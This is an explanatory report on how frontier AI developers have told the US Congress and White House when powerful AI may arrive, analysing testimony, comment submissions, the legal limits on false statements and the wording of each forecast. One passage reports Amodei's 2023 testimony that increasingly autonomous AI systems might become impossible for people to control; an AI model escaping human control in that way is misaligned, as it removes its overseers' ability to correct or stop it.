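# What AI developers tell governments about when powerful AI will arrive

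## What are these documents, and what binds the people who write them?

Frontier developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several have told the US government when they expect AI to match or surpass human experts across most intellectual work, and some have added forecasts about AI that does AI research. They made these forecasts in comments to the White House, testimony before Congress and correspondence with legislators. A timeline claim is any statement that an AI capability will or may exist by a stated time.

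Developers' forecasts matter to officials because power stations and export controls take years to put in place. A government that expects very capable AI in two years will plan differently from one that expects it in twenty. Developers know more than anyone else about their own unreleased systems, but they also sell those systems, raise money on their promise and lobby over the laws that govern them. A formal filing seems more credible than a remark on a podcast, but how much more depends on how people write it and what happens to them if it turns out wrong.

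### How the documents come about

A request for information is a government agency's public call for comments before it makes policy. The most important one for this report was issued in February 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy sought ideas for the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy of July 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) made replies voluntary and limited each person or institution to one response of up to 15 pages. Each response had to name the person or organisation filing it and include a sentence letting the government reuse the contents without attribution. The notice did not require an oath or evidence for factual claims, and it did not provide for follow-up questions. NITRD, the federal computing-research programme whose office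 collected the comments, posted 10,068 of them with a disclaimer that they do not represent the government's views.

Company policy and legal staff normally draft these responses, though the public record rarely names the drafters. Anthropic (2025) answered in ten pages on company letterhead, with "we" throughout and no named signatory. OpenAI's answer came from Lehane (2025), then its vice president for global affairs, a policy job. Lehane (2025) wrote to the same White House office again that October as chief global affairs officer. Readers can't tell which researchers, if any, checked either company's forecasts.

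Written testimony is the prepared statement a witness files with a legislative committee before a hearing. Senate witnesses must generally file it at least one day ahead, and most committees set their own deadlines of 24 to 72 hours, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees seldom limit its length. The House requires more, according to the Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Witnesses from outside government must attach a curriculum vitae and list any federal grants or contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the hearing. They must also disclose any position as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

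Testimony is given in one person's name, but the wording may be the company's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025. His prepared statement, printed in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), has a passage on how AI improves and gets cheaper that matches Lehane's March submission almost word for word. The two documents are therefore weak corroboration for each other, though the overlap doesn't show who wrote the passage first.

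At the hearing, witnesses usually read a shortened version of their written statement and then take questions. Altman told the senators that he would depart from his script, and he talked about growing up in St. Louis with a computer in the attic. In his opening remarks, he left out the forecasts in his written statement that gave dates. The Senate Commerce Committee printed both versions, so a citation of "Altman's testimony" is ambiguous unless it specifies the written or spoken one.

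Questioning is the only stage when someone can challenge the witness on the spot. House members get five minutes each per witness, at least in the first round, and several Senate committees apply a similar limit. That is little time to establish what a chief executive means by human-level AI, let alone why they predict one year rather than another. Committee staff often draft the questions. The witness answers in person, though in the House a lawyer may sit alongside to advise.

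Legislators can also send questions for the record, which the witness answers in writing after the hearing. Nine senators sent some to Altman. The replies carry his name but mostly use "we" for the company, which suggests that staff wrote them. Senators can't interrupt a written reply to press for a direct answer. When Senator Edward Markey asked how many gigawatt-hours of energy OpenAI had used to train its model GPT-4.1, the reply described the company's work on efficiency but gave no figure.

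Letters are the least constrained form. Legislators write to companies with questions, and companies reply or send letters supporting or opposing a bill. The company chooses who signs its letter, how long it is, and what to leave out. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* described two letters from Representative Greg Casar's office in August 2026 that carried 23 numbered questions and a deadline. Such a deadline has no legal force of its own. A witness may decline even an invitation to testify unless the committee then issues a subpoena, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) noted in a guide to House hearings.

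### What the law punishes

The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes the two relevant federal criminal statutes. The broader one, section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code, makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement, even when not under oath, in a matter within the jurisdiction of any of the three branches of the federal government. A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the body that receives it, even if no one believed it. The maximum penalty in ordinary cases is five years in prison, and courts have convicted corporations as well as individuals. The statute should clearly cover a response to a White House request for information, since the office that receives it is doing its official job.

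Section 1001 covers false statements to Congress only in part. In 1995 the Supreme Court overturned the long-settled reading of the statute in *Hubbard v. United States*. Congress amended it the next year to restore what the Justice Department describes as its ability to prosecute false statements to the judicial and legislative branches. Under that amendment, the *False Statements Accountability Act of 1996*, section 1001 applies to legislative matters in only two situations. The first is administration, such as procurement, personnel and documents that the law requires someone to file with Congress. The second is "any investigation or review" that a committee, subcommittee, commission or office of Congress conducts under its authority and in line with the rules of its chamber.

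Whether a general policy hearing counts as an "investigation or review" is debatable. The Congressional Research Service lists congressional hearings among the settings that section 1001 covers, but the statute's wording is narrower. A company's reply to a few individual members, with no committee inquiry behind it, seems even less likely to qualify. In 2004, the federal appeals court in Washington held that a false statement to a Capitol Police officer fell outside the clause because the statement had nothing to do with Congress's power to investigate or review.

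Perjury, under section 1621, does require an oath. The witness must willfully state something material "which he does not believe to be true", and prosecutors must prove it false with two witnesses, or with one witness and independent corroboration. Literal truth is a defence. In *Bronston v. United States*, a man was asked under oath whether he had ever held a Swiss bank account. He had, but he answered only that his company had, which was also true. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction and held that the questioner is responsible for catching evasive answers. Lower courts have since read the case narrowly, and ambiguous wording does little to protect a witness who understood the question.

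Most witnesses on AI policy are not sworn in. Any senator may administer an oath, but the Congressional Research Service reports that most Senate committees rarely require one at legislative hearings; oaths are more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. In the House, the chair decides. The official record of the May 2025 hearing shows no oath between the chairman's introductions and Altman's opening statement. House Democrats demanded answers "under oath" when they called for hearings with AI chief executives in August 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). An oath would add less than it seems to, because perjury carries the same five-year maximum sentence as an unsworn false statement and is harder to prove. The main legal gain is that nobody would have to argue about whether the hearing was an investigation.

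Neither statute applies easily to forecasts. Suppose a chief executive swears in 2025 that human-level AI will arrive by 2028, believes it, and is wrong. In 2025 there was not yet a fact to misreport, and the executive did not know or believe the forecast to be untrue. Its failure would prove only bad judgement. An insincere forecast is different in principle, because "we are confident" describes a present state of mind. Internal messages might show that the company's leaders did not expect human-level AI for decades. A prosecutor would still have to prove what the speaker believed about a term that Altman called "weakly defined" in his written statement.

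A company takes on a legal risk when it tells the government about present facts, a risk it avoids when it describes what AI will do in three years. Altman told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Anthropic told the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development. Usage logs and test results exist for claims like these, and an executive who knew that they contradicted the claim would have made a false statement in the ordinary sense. A company takes the same risk when it tells the government how much of its code AI writes today.

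Leaving information out is mostly safe too. Section 1001 covers concealing a material fact only if the speaker had a legal duty to disclose it. A company that files its boldest forecast and omits the doubts of half its researchers has probably broken no law, unless another rule required it to report them.

The remaining constraint is reputation, because hearing transcripts stay public and people do go back to them. Altman's 2025 statement, for example, cited what his co-founder Greg Brockman had told a Senate hearing in 2016.

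### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that performs at human level across many fields, though companies define it differently and loosely. Altman's written statement to the Senate Commerce Committee describes a system that can "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". It doesn't specify how many fields, how complex the problems must be, or whether "human level" means the level of an average worker or a leading specialist. Lehane used the term in the opening paragraph of OpenAI's March submission without defining it there.

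Anthropic prefers "powerful AI" and gave the White House a fuller definition. A powerful AI system has four properties:

- It matches or exceeds the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
- It can use every interface open to a human doing digital work. It handles text, audio and video, controls a mouse and keyboard, and browses the internet.
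- It can reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a very capable employee would.
- It can act on the physical world by controlling laboratory equipment, robotic systems and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Anthropic's shorthand for such a system is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and its submission put the earliest arrival at late 2026 or 2027. A system must have all four properties to qualify, and some are easier to check than others. Testing whether a model can operate a web browser takes an afternoon, but there is no agreed test for matching Nobel Prize winners "across most disciplines". A model might prove hard theorems and still have poor judgement about which experiment to run next.

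Automated AI research means AI systems designing, testing and training AI systems with little human help. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build more capable successors, which build the next ones in turn. Automated research could exist without the runaway acceleration that many people associate with recursive self-improvement, though the two are often confused. A company could hand nearly all of its research work to AI and still see each new model take as long as the last, for instance because it has to wait for computing power. A company where AI writes most of the code, while humans choose the experiments and judge the results, has not reached automated AI research.

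### Taking a timeline claim apart

It helps to break a timeline claim into six parts: the capability, the date, the verb, the stated confidence, the conditions, and who vouches for it. For example, the vice president for policy at an imaginary AI company might write in response to a request for information, "If spending on computing keeps growing at its current pace, we are confident that AI systems able to do most of our researchers' work could exist as early as 2029."

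| Part | In the invented sentence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "AI systems able to do most of our researchers' work" | Most tasks, or most hours? Does the hardest tenth still need people? |
| Date | "as early as 2029" | An earliest date only. The sentence has no latest date. |
| Verb | "could exist" | A possibility. "Exist" might mean in the laboratory and not on sale. |
| Stated confidence | "we are confident" | Confident that it could happen, which is much weaker than confident that it will. |
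| Conditions | "If spending on computing keeps growing at its current pace" | Any slowdown in spending releases the company from the claim. |
| Who vouches | "we", over a policy executive's name | Unsworn, with no questioning, and no researcher named. |

The sentence sounds firm, but almost nothing could refute it. If 2029 passes without such a system, the company can say it gave only an earliest date. A forecaster who puts the chance of success by 2029 at 60 percent could sign it, and so could one who puts it at 10 percent and expects such a system in the late 2030s. Readers can't tell which of them wrote it. "We put the chance at 60 percent by the end of 2029" would be bolder and more useful, because readers could score it against the company's other forecasts.

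The parts also show where a claim changes when someone repeats it. Suppose a legislator reads the sentence and tells a hearing that "the company says AI will do its own research by 2029". The legislator has expanded the capability from most of the work to all of it, replaced "could" with "will", turned an earliest date into a deadline, and dropped the condition. If no such system exists at the end of 2029, the legislator's version will be clearly false, while the company's original will be as hard to fault as when it was submitted.

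## What did developers tell legislators before 2025?

In 2016, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told senators that AGI models "were probably between 10 and 100 years away", according to *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025). Altman repeated the estimate to Congress to show how far the field had come. He wrote that OpenAI was now "confident" of reaching that milestone while President Trump was in office, which means by January 2029.

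### Brockman and Clark, 2016 to 2018

Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, appeared before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 30 November 2016. Sen. Ted Cruz's office described the session as the first that Congress had devoted solely to AI (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). OpenAI was then a non-profit about a year old, with no product to sell.

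The written *Statement of Greg Brockman* gives no date for AGI. Brockman's closest comment on timing was a warning against excitement, in which he noted that "advanced AI has seemed just around the corner for decades". He wrote that the field was moving from narrow systems, which do one thing very well, to general ones that could solve many tasks and improvise when they ran into trouble, but he gave no schedule for this change. He wanted the government to track the field itself, forecast its progress and predict when significant applications would arrive. He also wanted more public money for basic research, and Route Fifty (2016) reported him saying of such research that "we cannot do too much".

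According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), published the day after the hearing, Brockman said there that general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away" and that it was more important to answer the questions people could answer now. Altman therefore had the range right, but his "probably" is less certain because The Register used the weaker "could be". The Register was paraphrasing, so its report doesn't show which word Brockman used.

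Counted from the hearing, Brockman's range runs from 2026 to 2116. A legislator could have done almost nothing with so wide a range, except perhaps conclude that the matter could wait. Altman's contrast is also less dramatic than it sounds, because January 2029 is a little over 12 years after Brockman spoke and falls inside his range. OpenAI had moved to the early end of its old forecast.

Two OpenAI witnesses testified to the House in 2018, and neither gave a date for AGI. In April, Jack Clark, the company's strategy and communications director, told an Oversight subcommittee that progress, "if anything, is set to accelerate in the coming years" (Clark, 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). His main evidence was image recognition, where accuracy on a standard test rose from about 85 percent in 2012 to around 98 percent in 2017. The dated forecasts in his testimony were other people's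 estimates of job losses, which he compared to show how much they disagreed. McKinsey's estimate alone ranged from 400 million to 800 million jobs destroyed worldwide by 2030.

Clark then wrote that, however well-meaning he and the other witnesses were, the surest way for the subcommittee to get a correct view of a subject was to learn about it directly. He suggested that Congress might revive the Office of Technology Assessment, a bipartisan body that had written more than 700 reports for the government before it closed in 1995.

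Brockman returned on 26 June 2018 for a joint hearing of two House subcommittees (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). This time he wrote about AGI at length, defining it in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". His examples included starting companies, making business deals and writing books. This definition is much more demanding than the one in Altman's 2025 statement, where AGI only has to work "at human level, in many fields". A system could meet Altman's definition without meeting Brockman's, so "that milestone" in Altman's sentence may not be quite the one OpenAI had in mind in 2018.

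Brockman wrote that AGI "may happen sooner than is commonly believed", basing his argument on growth in computing power. An OpenAI study had found that the computing used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. Moore's Law, the older rule of thumb for hardware progress, would have given a 12-fold increase over the same period. More than 45 startups were building new AI hardware, and he expected computing to increase substantially each year for at least five more years, until 2023 or later.

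He left open whether that would be enough to produce AGI or whether the field would have to wait for a further breakthrough. "We don't know the answer to this question yet," he wrote, and he thought it unwise to be too confident either way. He was willing to put a date on the growth of the input but not on what it would produce. This was more useful to a legislator than the 2016 range, because it came with a trend that someone outside the company could follow.

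### Altman in May 2023

Sam Altman of OpenAI testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 16 May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. The committee swears in its witnesses by custom, so he was under oath.

Altman's written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), was mostly about products and safeguards. In it, he described current models as "large-scale statistical prediction machines" that worked somewhat like autocomplete. His remarks about timing came when senators questioned him, and the printed record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes two relevant ones.

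Altman made the first in answer to Senator Mazie Hirono, who couldn't picture how a licensing scheme for AI would work. He said he wanted licences for future systems, not current models. He told her that the move towards AGI "may take a long time. I'm not sure." Near the end of the hearing, he said that senators should also discuss the risks of more capable systems. He wasn't sure how far away those were either, "but maybe not super far".

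People can quote Altman's first remark as evidence that he told Congress AGI was distant, and his second as evidence of the opposite. But the remarks are about slightly different things, since the second concerned "more capable" systems and didn't name AGI. Neither remark gives a year or even a decade. Altman cited the technology as the reason to create a new federal licensing agency, but he declined to say when it would arrive.

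Altman was much firmer about his own company's current work and plans, which were within his control. Senator Josh Hawley asked about an open letter that called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Altman replied that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months.

The numerical estimates came from another witness, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI hype. He said that AGI was not that close and suggested "maybe let's say it's 50 years". Later in the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him how soon AI might become self-aware or learn by itself. Marcus said he had no idea about self-awareness, but that much greater self-improvement could come in 2 years or in 20.

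### Amodei in July 2023

Ten weeks later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also testified under oath before the same subcommittee. He asked the senators to make policy for where the technology would be in two to three years.

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI into three periods. Short-term risks, such as bias, breaches of privacy and misinformation, were already present or about to be. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, when AI systems might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them "to cause large-scale destruction, particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come from increasingly autonomous systems, which people might be unable to control and which could at the extreme threaten humanity as a whole. He gave no date for this last period, which he called "abstract and distant",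 but he thought its risks "at least potentially real" and suggested that legislators approach them indirectly, by practising on nearer ones.

Amodei gave the Senate a timeline of two to three years for a particular kind of danger, and did not say that human-level AI would exist by 2026. He also wrote that, on a "straightforward extrapolation", AI systems in two to three years "may facilitate extraordinary insights" across much of science and engineering, and he expected this to cause a revolution in scientific discovery. He listed cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, as well as biology, among the fields where he feared large-scale misuse, but he described research only for biology.

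Anthropic had spent six months on that research with biosecurity experts, whom Amodei didn't name. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require specialised knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and the difficulty of getting it helps prevent attacks. The researchers studied whether AI systems could supply this knowledge and found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the harder steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei said that extending the trend to the systems Anthropic expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would by then supply every missing step.

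Amodei described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any senator a fuller private briefing. He had an obvious reason, since a public list of the steps that AI could help with would be useful to an attacker, but this left the subcommittee with very little to check. The testimony doesn't include the number of steps the researchers tested, how often the models succeeded, or how earlier models had done on the same questions. The missing results for earlier models matter most, because an extrapolation needs at least two points and the senators got only one, the performance of the models of 2023. Amodei added that the government officials and private researchers Anthropic had briefed all "found our results disquieting". Their reaction is some evidence that the results existed and looked serious to outsiders, but it doesn't help anyone judge the date.

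Amodei based his rate of progress on general figures about AI. He proposed measuring a system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about every year. Amodei didn't multiply these figures for the senators, but together they imply growth of about 6-fold to 20-fold a year, or about 30-fold to 8,000-fold over two to three years. They don't show how much growth is needed before a model can supply the last missing step in making a weapon.

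This was close to the argument Brockman had made to the House five years earlier. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was the first-named author of the study of computing power that Brockman cited in 2018, and he reminded the senators that he had been among the first to document the trend. Growth in computing power had not sped up in between. The earlier rate, doubling every 3.5 months, comes to about 11-fold a year, while Amodei's 2023 figures for chips and their speed give between 3-fold and 10-fold. Unlike Brockman, Amodei had tests on a particular task that models could already partly do. Those tests made it reasonable to talk about years instead of decades for that task, but his choice of two to three years rather than, say, five still rested on projections that Anthropic did not share.

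The written forecast was also conditional. Amodei warned that AI might supply every missing step "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place", and that this "could" greatly widen the range of people capable of a large-scale attack. The condition makes it hard to judge whether the forecast was right. If a model had the knowledge by July 2026, when the forecast period ended, but its safeguards kept users from getting at it, the answer would depend on whether Amodei meant what the model could do or what a member of the public could get out of it. Either reading fits his wording.

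Amodei left out the condition in his opening statement. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108* records him giving the same extrapolation and the same "substantial risk", then going straight to "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He described Anthropic's own safeguards immediately afterward, so he was hardly hiding the point, but a senator who only listened heard a firmer forecast than one who had read the written testimony. Before Amodei spoke, Blumenthal had already rounded the timeline down to two years, according to the hearing's printed volume, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The volume's contents list no written follow-up questions to any witness.

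Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that Amodei had warned that AI was "much closer than anticipated to overtaking human intelligence". Neither his written testimony nor his opening statement contains that warning. Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer who runs an academic institute and not an AI company, came closer to it on the same panel. He said that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could come "within a few years or decades". He singled out five years as the worrying case.

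### How the forecasts changed

The timelines developers gave legislators fell from as much as a century at Brockman's first appearance to three years or less at Amodei's, but the forecasts were for different kinds of AI. Brockman gave a range for general AI, while Amodei gave one for systems that could provide dangerous expert help in biology and new insights in other sciences. Such systems might well arrive long before a machine that outperforms people at most paid work. Testimony on general AI became less specific, because Brockman offered a range in 2016 and Altman offered none in 2023.

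The forecasts became much more precise. Brockman's latest date was ten times as far off as his earliest, while Amodei's was one and a half times as far off. They seem to have become more precise because Amodei was forecasting a narrower capability. Anthropic could ask experts to test a model on the steps of a biological process and see how many it got right, whereas nobody in 2016 or 2023 had a comparable test for AGI. Amodei placed the most autonomous and capable systems in a third period, which he didn't date, but by March 2025 Anthropic was giving the White House a date for something very like them.

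## What dates did developers give the White House in 2025?

In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that powerful AI would exist before President Trump left office in January 2029, and that it could arrive as early as late 2026 or 2027. No other large developer seems to have given the White House a date for anything comparable that year. OpenAI and Google mentioned AGI in their comments on the AI Action Plan but didn't give a year for it.

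The Office of Science and Technology Policy (2025) had asked for "priority actions" to include in the plan, so a company could answer in full without predicting anything. Anthropic volunteered its forecast and used it to argue that the government should treat the technology as a critical national asset.

### Anthropic's deadline and its earliest date

Anthropic predicted the arrival of powerful AI three times in ten pages, in different words each time. In the introduction, it stated without qualification that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. On the next page, after defining the term, it anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the conclusion, it repeated the 2029 deadline but added "we believe" and called the technology "extremely powerful", a phrase it hadn't defined.

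"As soon as" gives only an earliest date, so Anthropic's sentence would not be wrong if powerful AI came in 2028, in 2040 or never. It implies that the company saw a real chance of arrival by the end of 2027, but not how large a chance. The earliest date is also oddly imprecise, since "late 2026 or 2027" covers around 15 months, and Anthropic didn't explain why.

The sentence in the introduction is much bolder because Anthropic will have been wrong if nobody has built powerful AI by 20 January 2029. The two claims are compatible, since a person can think that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and will almost certainly arrive by early 2029.

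The two sentences are also more informative when read together. Suppose that "will be built" meant a 90 percent chance by January 2029, and that Anthropic saw almost no chance before October 2026. If those 90 percentage points are spread evenly over the just under 28 months between those dates, about 49 of them fall before the end of 2027. An official who took both sentences at face value should therefore have thought powerful AI about as likely as not by the end of 2027. Anthropic gave no probability, so this is only a rough estimate of what its words imply.

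Even the bolder sentence has some of the usual gaps that make a forecast hard to prove wrong. Anthropic didn't specify who would build the system, so a Chinese laboratory could fulfil the forecast as well as an American one. Anthropic also wrote "built" rather than "released", so a developer might have such a system in January 2029 without outsiders being able to tell. Several pages later, Anthropic warned that a shortage of electricity might force American developers to postpone research, which looks like a condition it left out of the forecast.

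Anthropic gave little evidence for its dates. It attributed the late 2026 or 2027 date to "current research trajectories" and referred readers to *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It didn't describe the trajectories or say which measurements it had extrapolated from, and it gave no evidence for the January 2029 deadline. Officials at the science office had no way to check the reasoning behind the forecast.

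PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a trade-press summary of the submissions, repeated the weaker claim. It reported that Anthropic projected that "as early as late 2026" AI systems "may rival Nobel laureates in reasoning ability". The summary kept the hedges but left out 2027, the other three properties in Anthropic's definition, and the January 2029 deadline. In its web announcement of the submission, Anthropic dropped "could" and wrote that it expected that powerful AI "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

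### Biology, cyberattacks and the economy

Anthropic also anticipated "dramatic capability advancements" over the next two to four years, particularly in areas that bear on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Counted from the submission, that period ends between March 2027 and March 2029.

In July 2023, Amodei had told senators that AI might supply every missing step in a biological attack within two to three years, so by July 2026 at the latest. The 2025 wording is too vague to tell whether Anthropic had pushed its forecast back. "Over the next 2-4 years" can describe progress that starts at once and continues throughout, and "dramatic" has no threshold, whereas supplying every missing step is a definite event.

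Anthropic offered better evidence than it had in 2023, when it gave senators one unpublished set of results for that year's models. This time it referred the White House to a public report on the testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the phrase "concerning improvements" at least implies a comparison with earlier models. Anthropic added that exercises with the US and UK government AI safety institutes had validated its findings. It also cited the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, had testified beside Amodei in 2023.

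Anthropic also reported a test of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. R1 answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. This is evidence about safeguards, not capability, and Anthropic acknowledged that R1 had no abilities that directly threatened national security. But Amodei had testified in 2023 that the danger would come if developers failed to put suitable guardrails in place, and at least one developer of a strong model had failed to do so.

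Anthropic's soonest forecast was that 2025 "will likely mark the beginning" of a period in which AI's impact on the economy would be broad and easier to see. None of the three companies' March submissions came closer than "likely" to giving a probability for a dated prediction. The forecast follows a description of the Anthropic Economic Index, which matches records of Claude use to a federal database of occupations. Anthropic admitted that the data and the method had limits. Usage records show which tasks people bring to Claude, but predicting effects on the whole economy within ten months requires a further argument.

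### OpenAI and Google on AGI

OpenAI filed a week after Anthropic, on 13 March. In the opening paragraph, Lehane wrote that America's AI sector "approaches artificial general intelligence" while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Lehane was giving 2030 as China's target for taking the lead, but a hurried official could easily have thought OpenAI expected AGI by then, because the sentence mentions both. He used the year again two pages later, also for China's target.

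Lehane's verb "approaches" suggests that AGI is near, as does his statement that "we are at the doorstep" of a new age of prosperity, but he gave no date, condition or level of confidence. His sentence about AGI would be equally true if it came in 2027 or 2050. The only period he gave for any effect of AI was "the next decade", over which it "could drive significant increased productivity". Eight weeks later, Altman told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's term, so the company was willing to put a date on AGI in a formal document, though it hadn't done so for the White House.

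Google filed on the same day as OpenAI and was more guarded. Its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions AGI once, on page 10 of 12, where it lists "progress toward Artificial General Intelligence" among the reasons for new federal work on national security. Google didn't define the term. "Progress toward" is weaker than "approaches", because researchers can make progress toward a goal they still think is decades off. Google's public announcement of the submission didn't mention AGI.

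The trends that Google did describe concern computing power. It wrote that the computing needed to train AI models had "historically doubled every six months", and that the computing needed to run them would grow by orders of magnitude in the coming years. Google used these figures to argue that data centres would need more electricity, and it drew no conclusion about what the models would be able to do. Doubling every six months is fourfold growth a year, well below the 11-fold a year that Brockman described to the House in 2018, though Google gave no dates or source for the trend and may have had a longer period in mind.

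### OpenAI's three scaling principles

Lehane offered three "scaling principles" instead of a date. They cover how capability changes with spending, how quickly prices fall, and how long AI takes to beat people at new tests. The same principles appear in Altman's written statement to the Senate that May.

Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". This means that every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. If increasing spending from $10 million to $100 million produces a certain gain, the next equal gain takes another $900 million, and the one after that another $9 billion. Resources used to run the model count too because OpenAI had found that a model also does better when it has more computing power while working on an answer.

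Lehane added that OpenAI believed the value of these equal steps to be "super-exponential". If value rose tenfold with each step, it would only keep pace with cost, and large models would earn no more per dollar than small ones. Super-exponential growth means that the multiple itself keeps rising, and once it passes ten, bigger models earn more per dollar than smaller ones. The commercial case for ever-larger models depends on this belief, and Lehane gave no data for it. He called the scaling laws "incredibly precise over many orders of magnitude", but those laws mostly forecast how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They don't measure intelligence in any agreed unit or show how much useful work a model can do at a given level.

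Lehane wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $1 in three years. His example was the price of a token, the small chunk of text by which companies bill for AI, which fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. A tenfold annual fall would have been only about 18-fold to 32-fold over those 15 to 18 months, so either his rule understates the usual decline or he picked an unusually good case. Even a tenfold annual fall is much faster than Moore's Law, which he cited for comparison and which implies growth of about 40 percent a year.

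The principle closest to a forecast concerns how quickly computers beat humans at a new benchmark, a standard test of some ability. According to Lehane, this used to take about 20 years, then five, then one or two, and OpenAI saw "no reason why those advancements will stop in the near future". If so, AI should beat humans by March 2027 at a typical benchmark published in March 2025.

There are good reasons not to read that as a forecast of AGI by 2027. Researchers tend to write tests that current models can partly do and that are easy to mark, so each test is short-lived partly because of how researchers choose them. Running a laboratory for a year is hard to turn into a benchmark. Lehane also presented these figures as support for the claim that "the amount of calendar time it takes to improve an AI model keeps decreasing", which is a different quantity. He named no benchmarks, so a reader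 couldn't check either the 20-year or the five-year figure.

The claim that progress is accelerating is also hard to reconcile with a logarithmic relationship. If resources grow tenfold every two years, that relationship gives equal gains every two years, which is a steady pace. For progress to accelerate, spending would have to grow by ever larger multiples, or researchers would have to get more out of the same resources. The fall in prices suggests that they do, but Lehane didn't make that connection.

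The principles imply that AI will keep improving for as long as investment keeps growing, and that anything it can do will be cheap a few years later. To work out a date for AGI, an official would also need to know how many more tenfold increases in investment it requires and how long each one takes. At the rate Google gave, training compute grows tenfold about every 20 months, so slightly more than two increases would fit between March 2025 and January 2029. If Altman's forecast to the Senate is right, and if more training compute were the only source of progress, AGI was only about two tenfold increases away when Lehane wrote. Better algorithms and more computing at the time of answering would let AI advance by the equivalent of more than two increases in that period. OpenAI didn't tell the White House how many it thought were left.

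### Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Mistral

After the government released all the comments on 24 April, PYMNTS also summarised the submissions of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. It reported no dated forecast of AI capability from any of them. The summary lists what each company wanted from the government, so PYMNTS could have left out a passing remark about AGI. But its entry on Anthropic opens with the late 2026 date, so it would probably have included a forecast as striking from the others.

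Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reported that Microsoft was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025, and that Amazon expected AI to need a great deal of electricity. It also quoted Meta's argument that open-source models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". It quoted no estimate from Meta of when anyone might win, or what winning would involve.

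None of these companies had to explain why it gave the White House no date. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google have public shareholders, who can sue over misleading statements about the business, so their lawyers may be wary of bold predictions. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had no public shareholders and gave no date either. The companies may also have disagreed with Anthropic about timing, or thought a forecast wouldn't help them get what they wanted.

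Few readers seem to have noticed the lack of dates. Just Security, a law and policy website, compared the submissions of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a range of think tanks and trade groups. Its core themes included energy, state laws, export controls and copyright, but not the arrival of powerful AI. It did quote Anthropic's prediction about economic effects in 2025, under jobs and the economy.

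### Later submissions to the same office

The science office and NITRD also collected 333 comments that year on a new plan for federal AI research, which was to cover the next three to five years. Anthropic's January 2029 deadline falls inside that period, so if Anthropic was right, the plan would have to deal with powerful AI while still in force. The officials writing the plan had also committed to considering the Action Plan comments, which included Anthropic's forecast.

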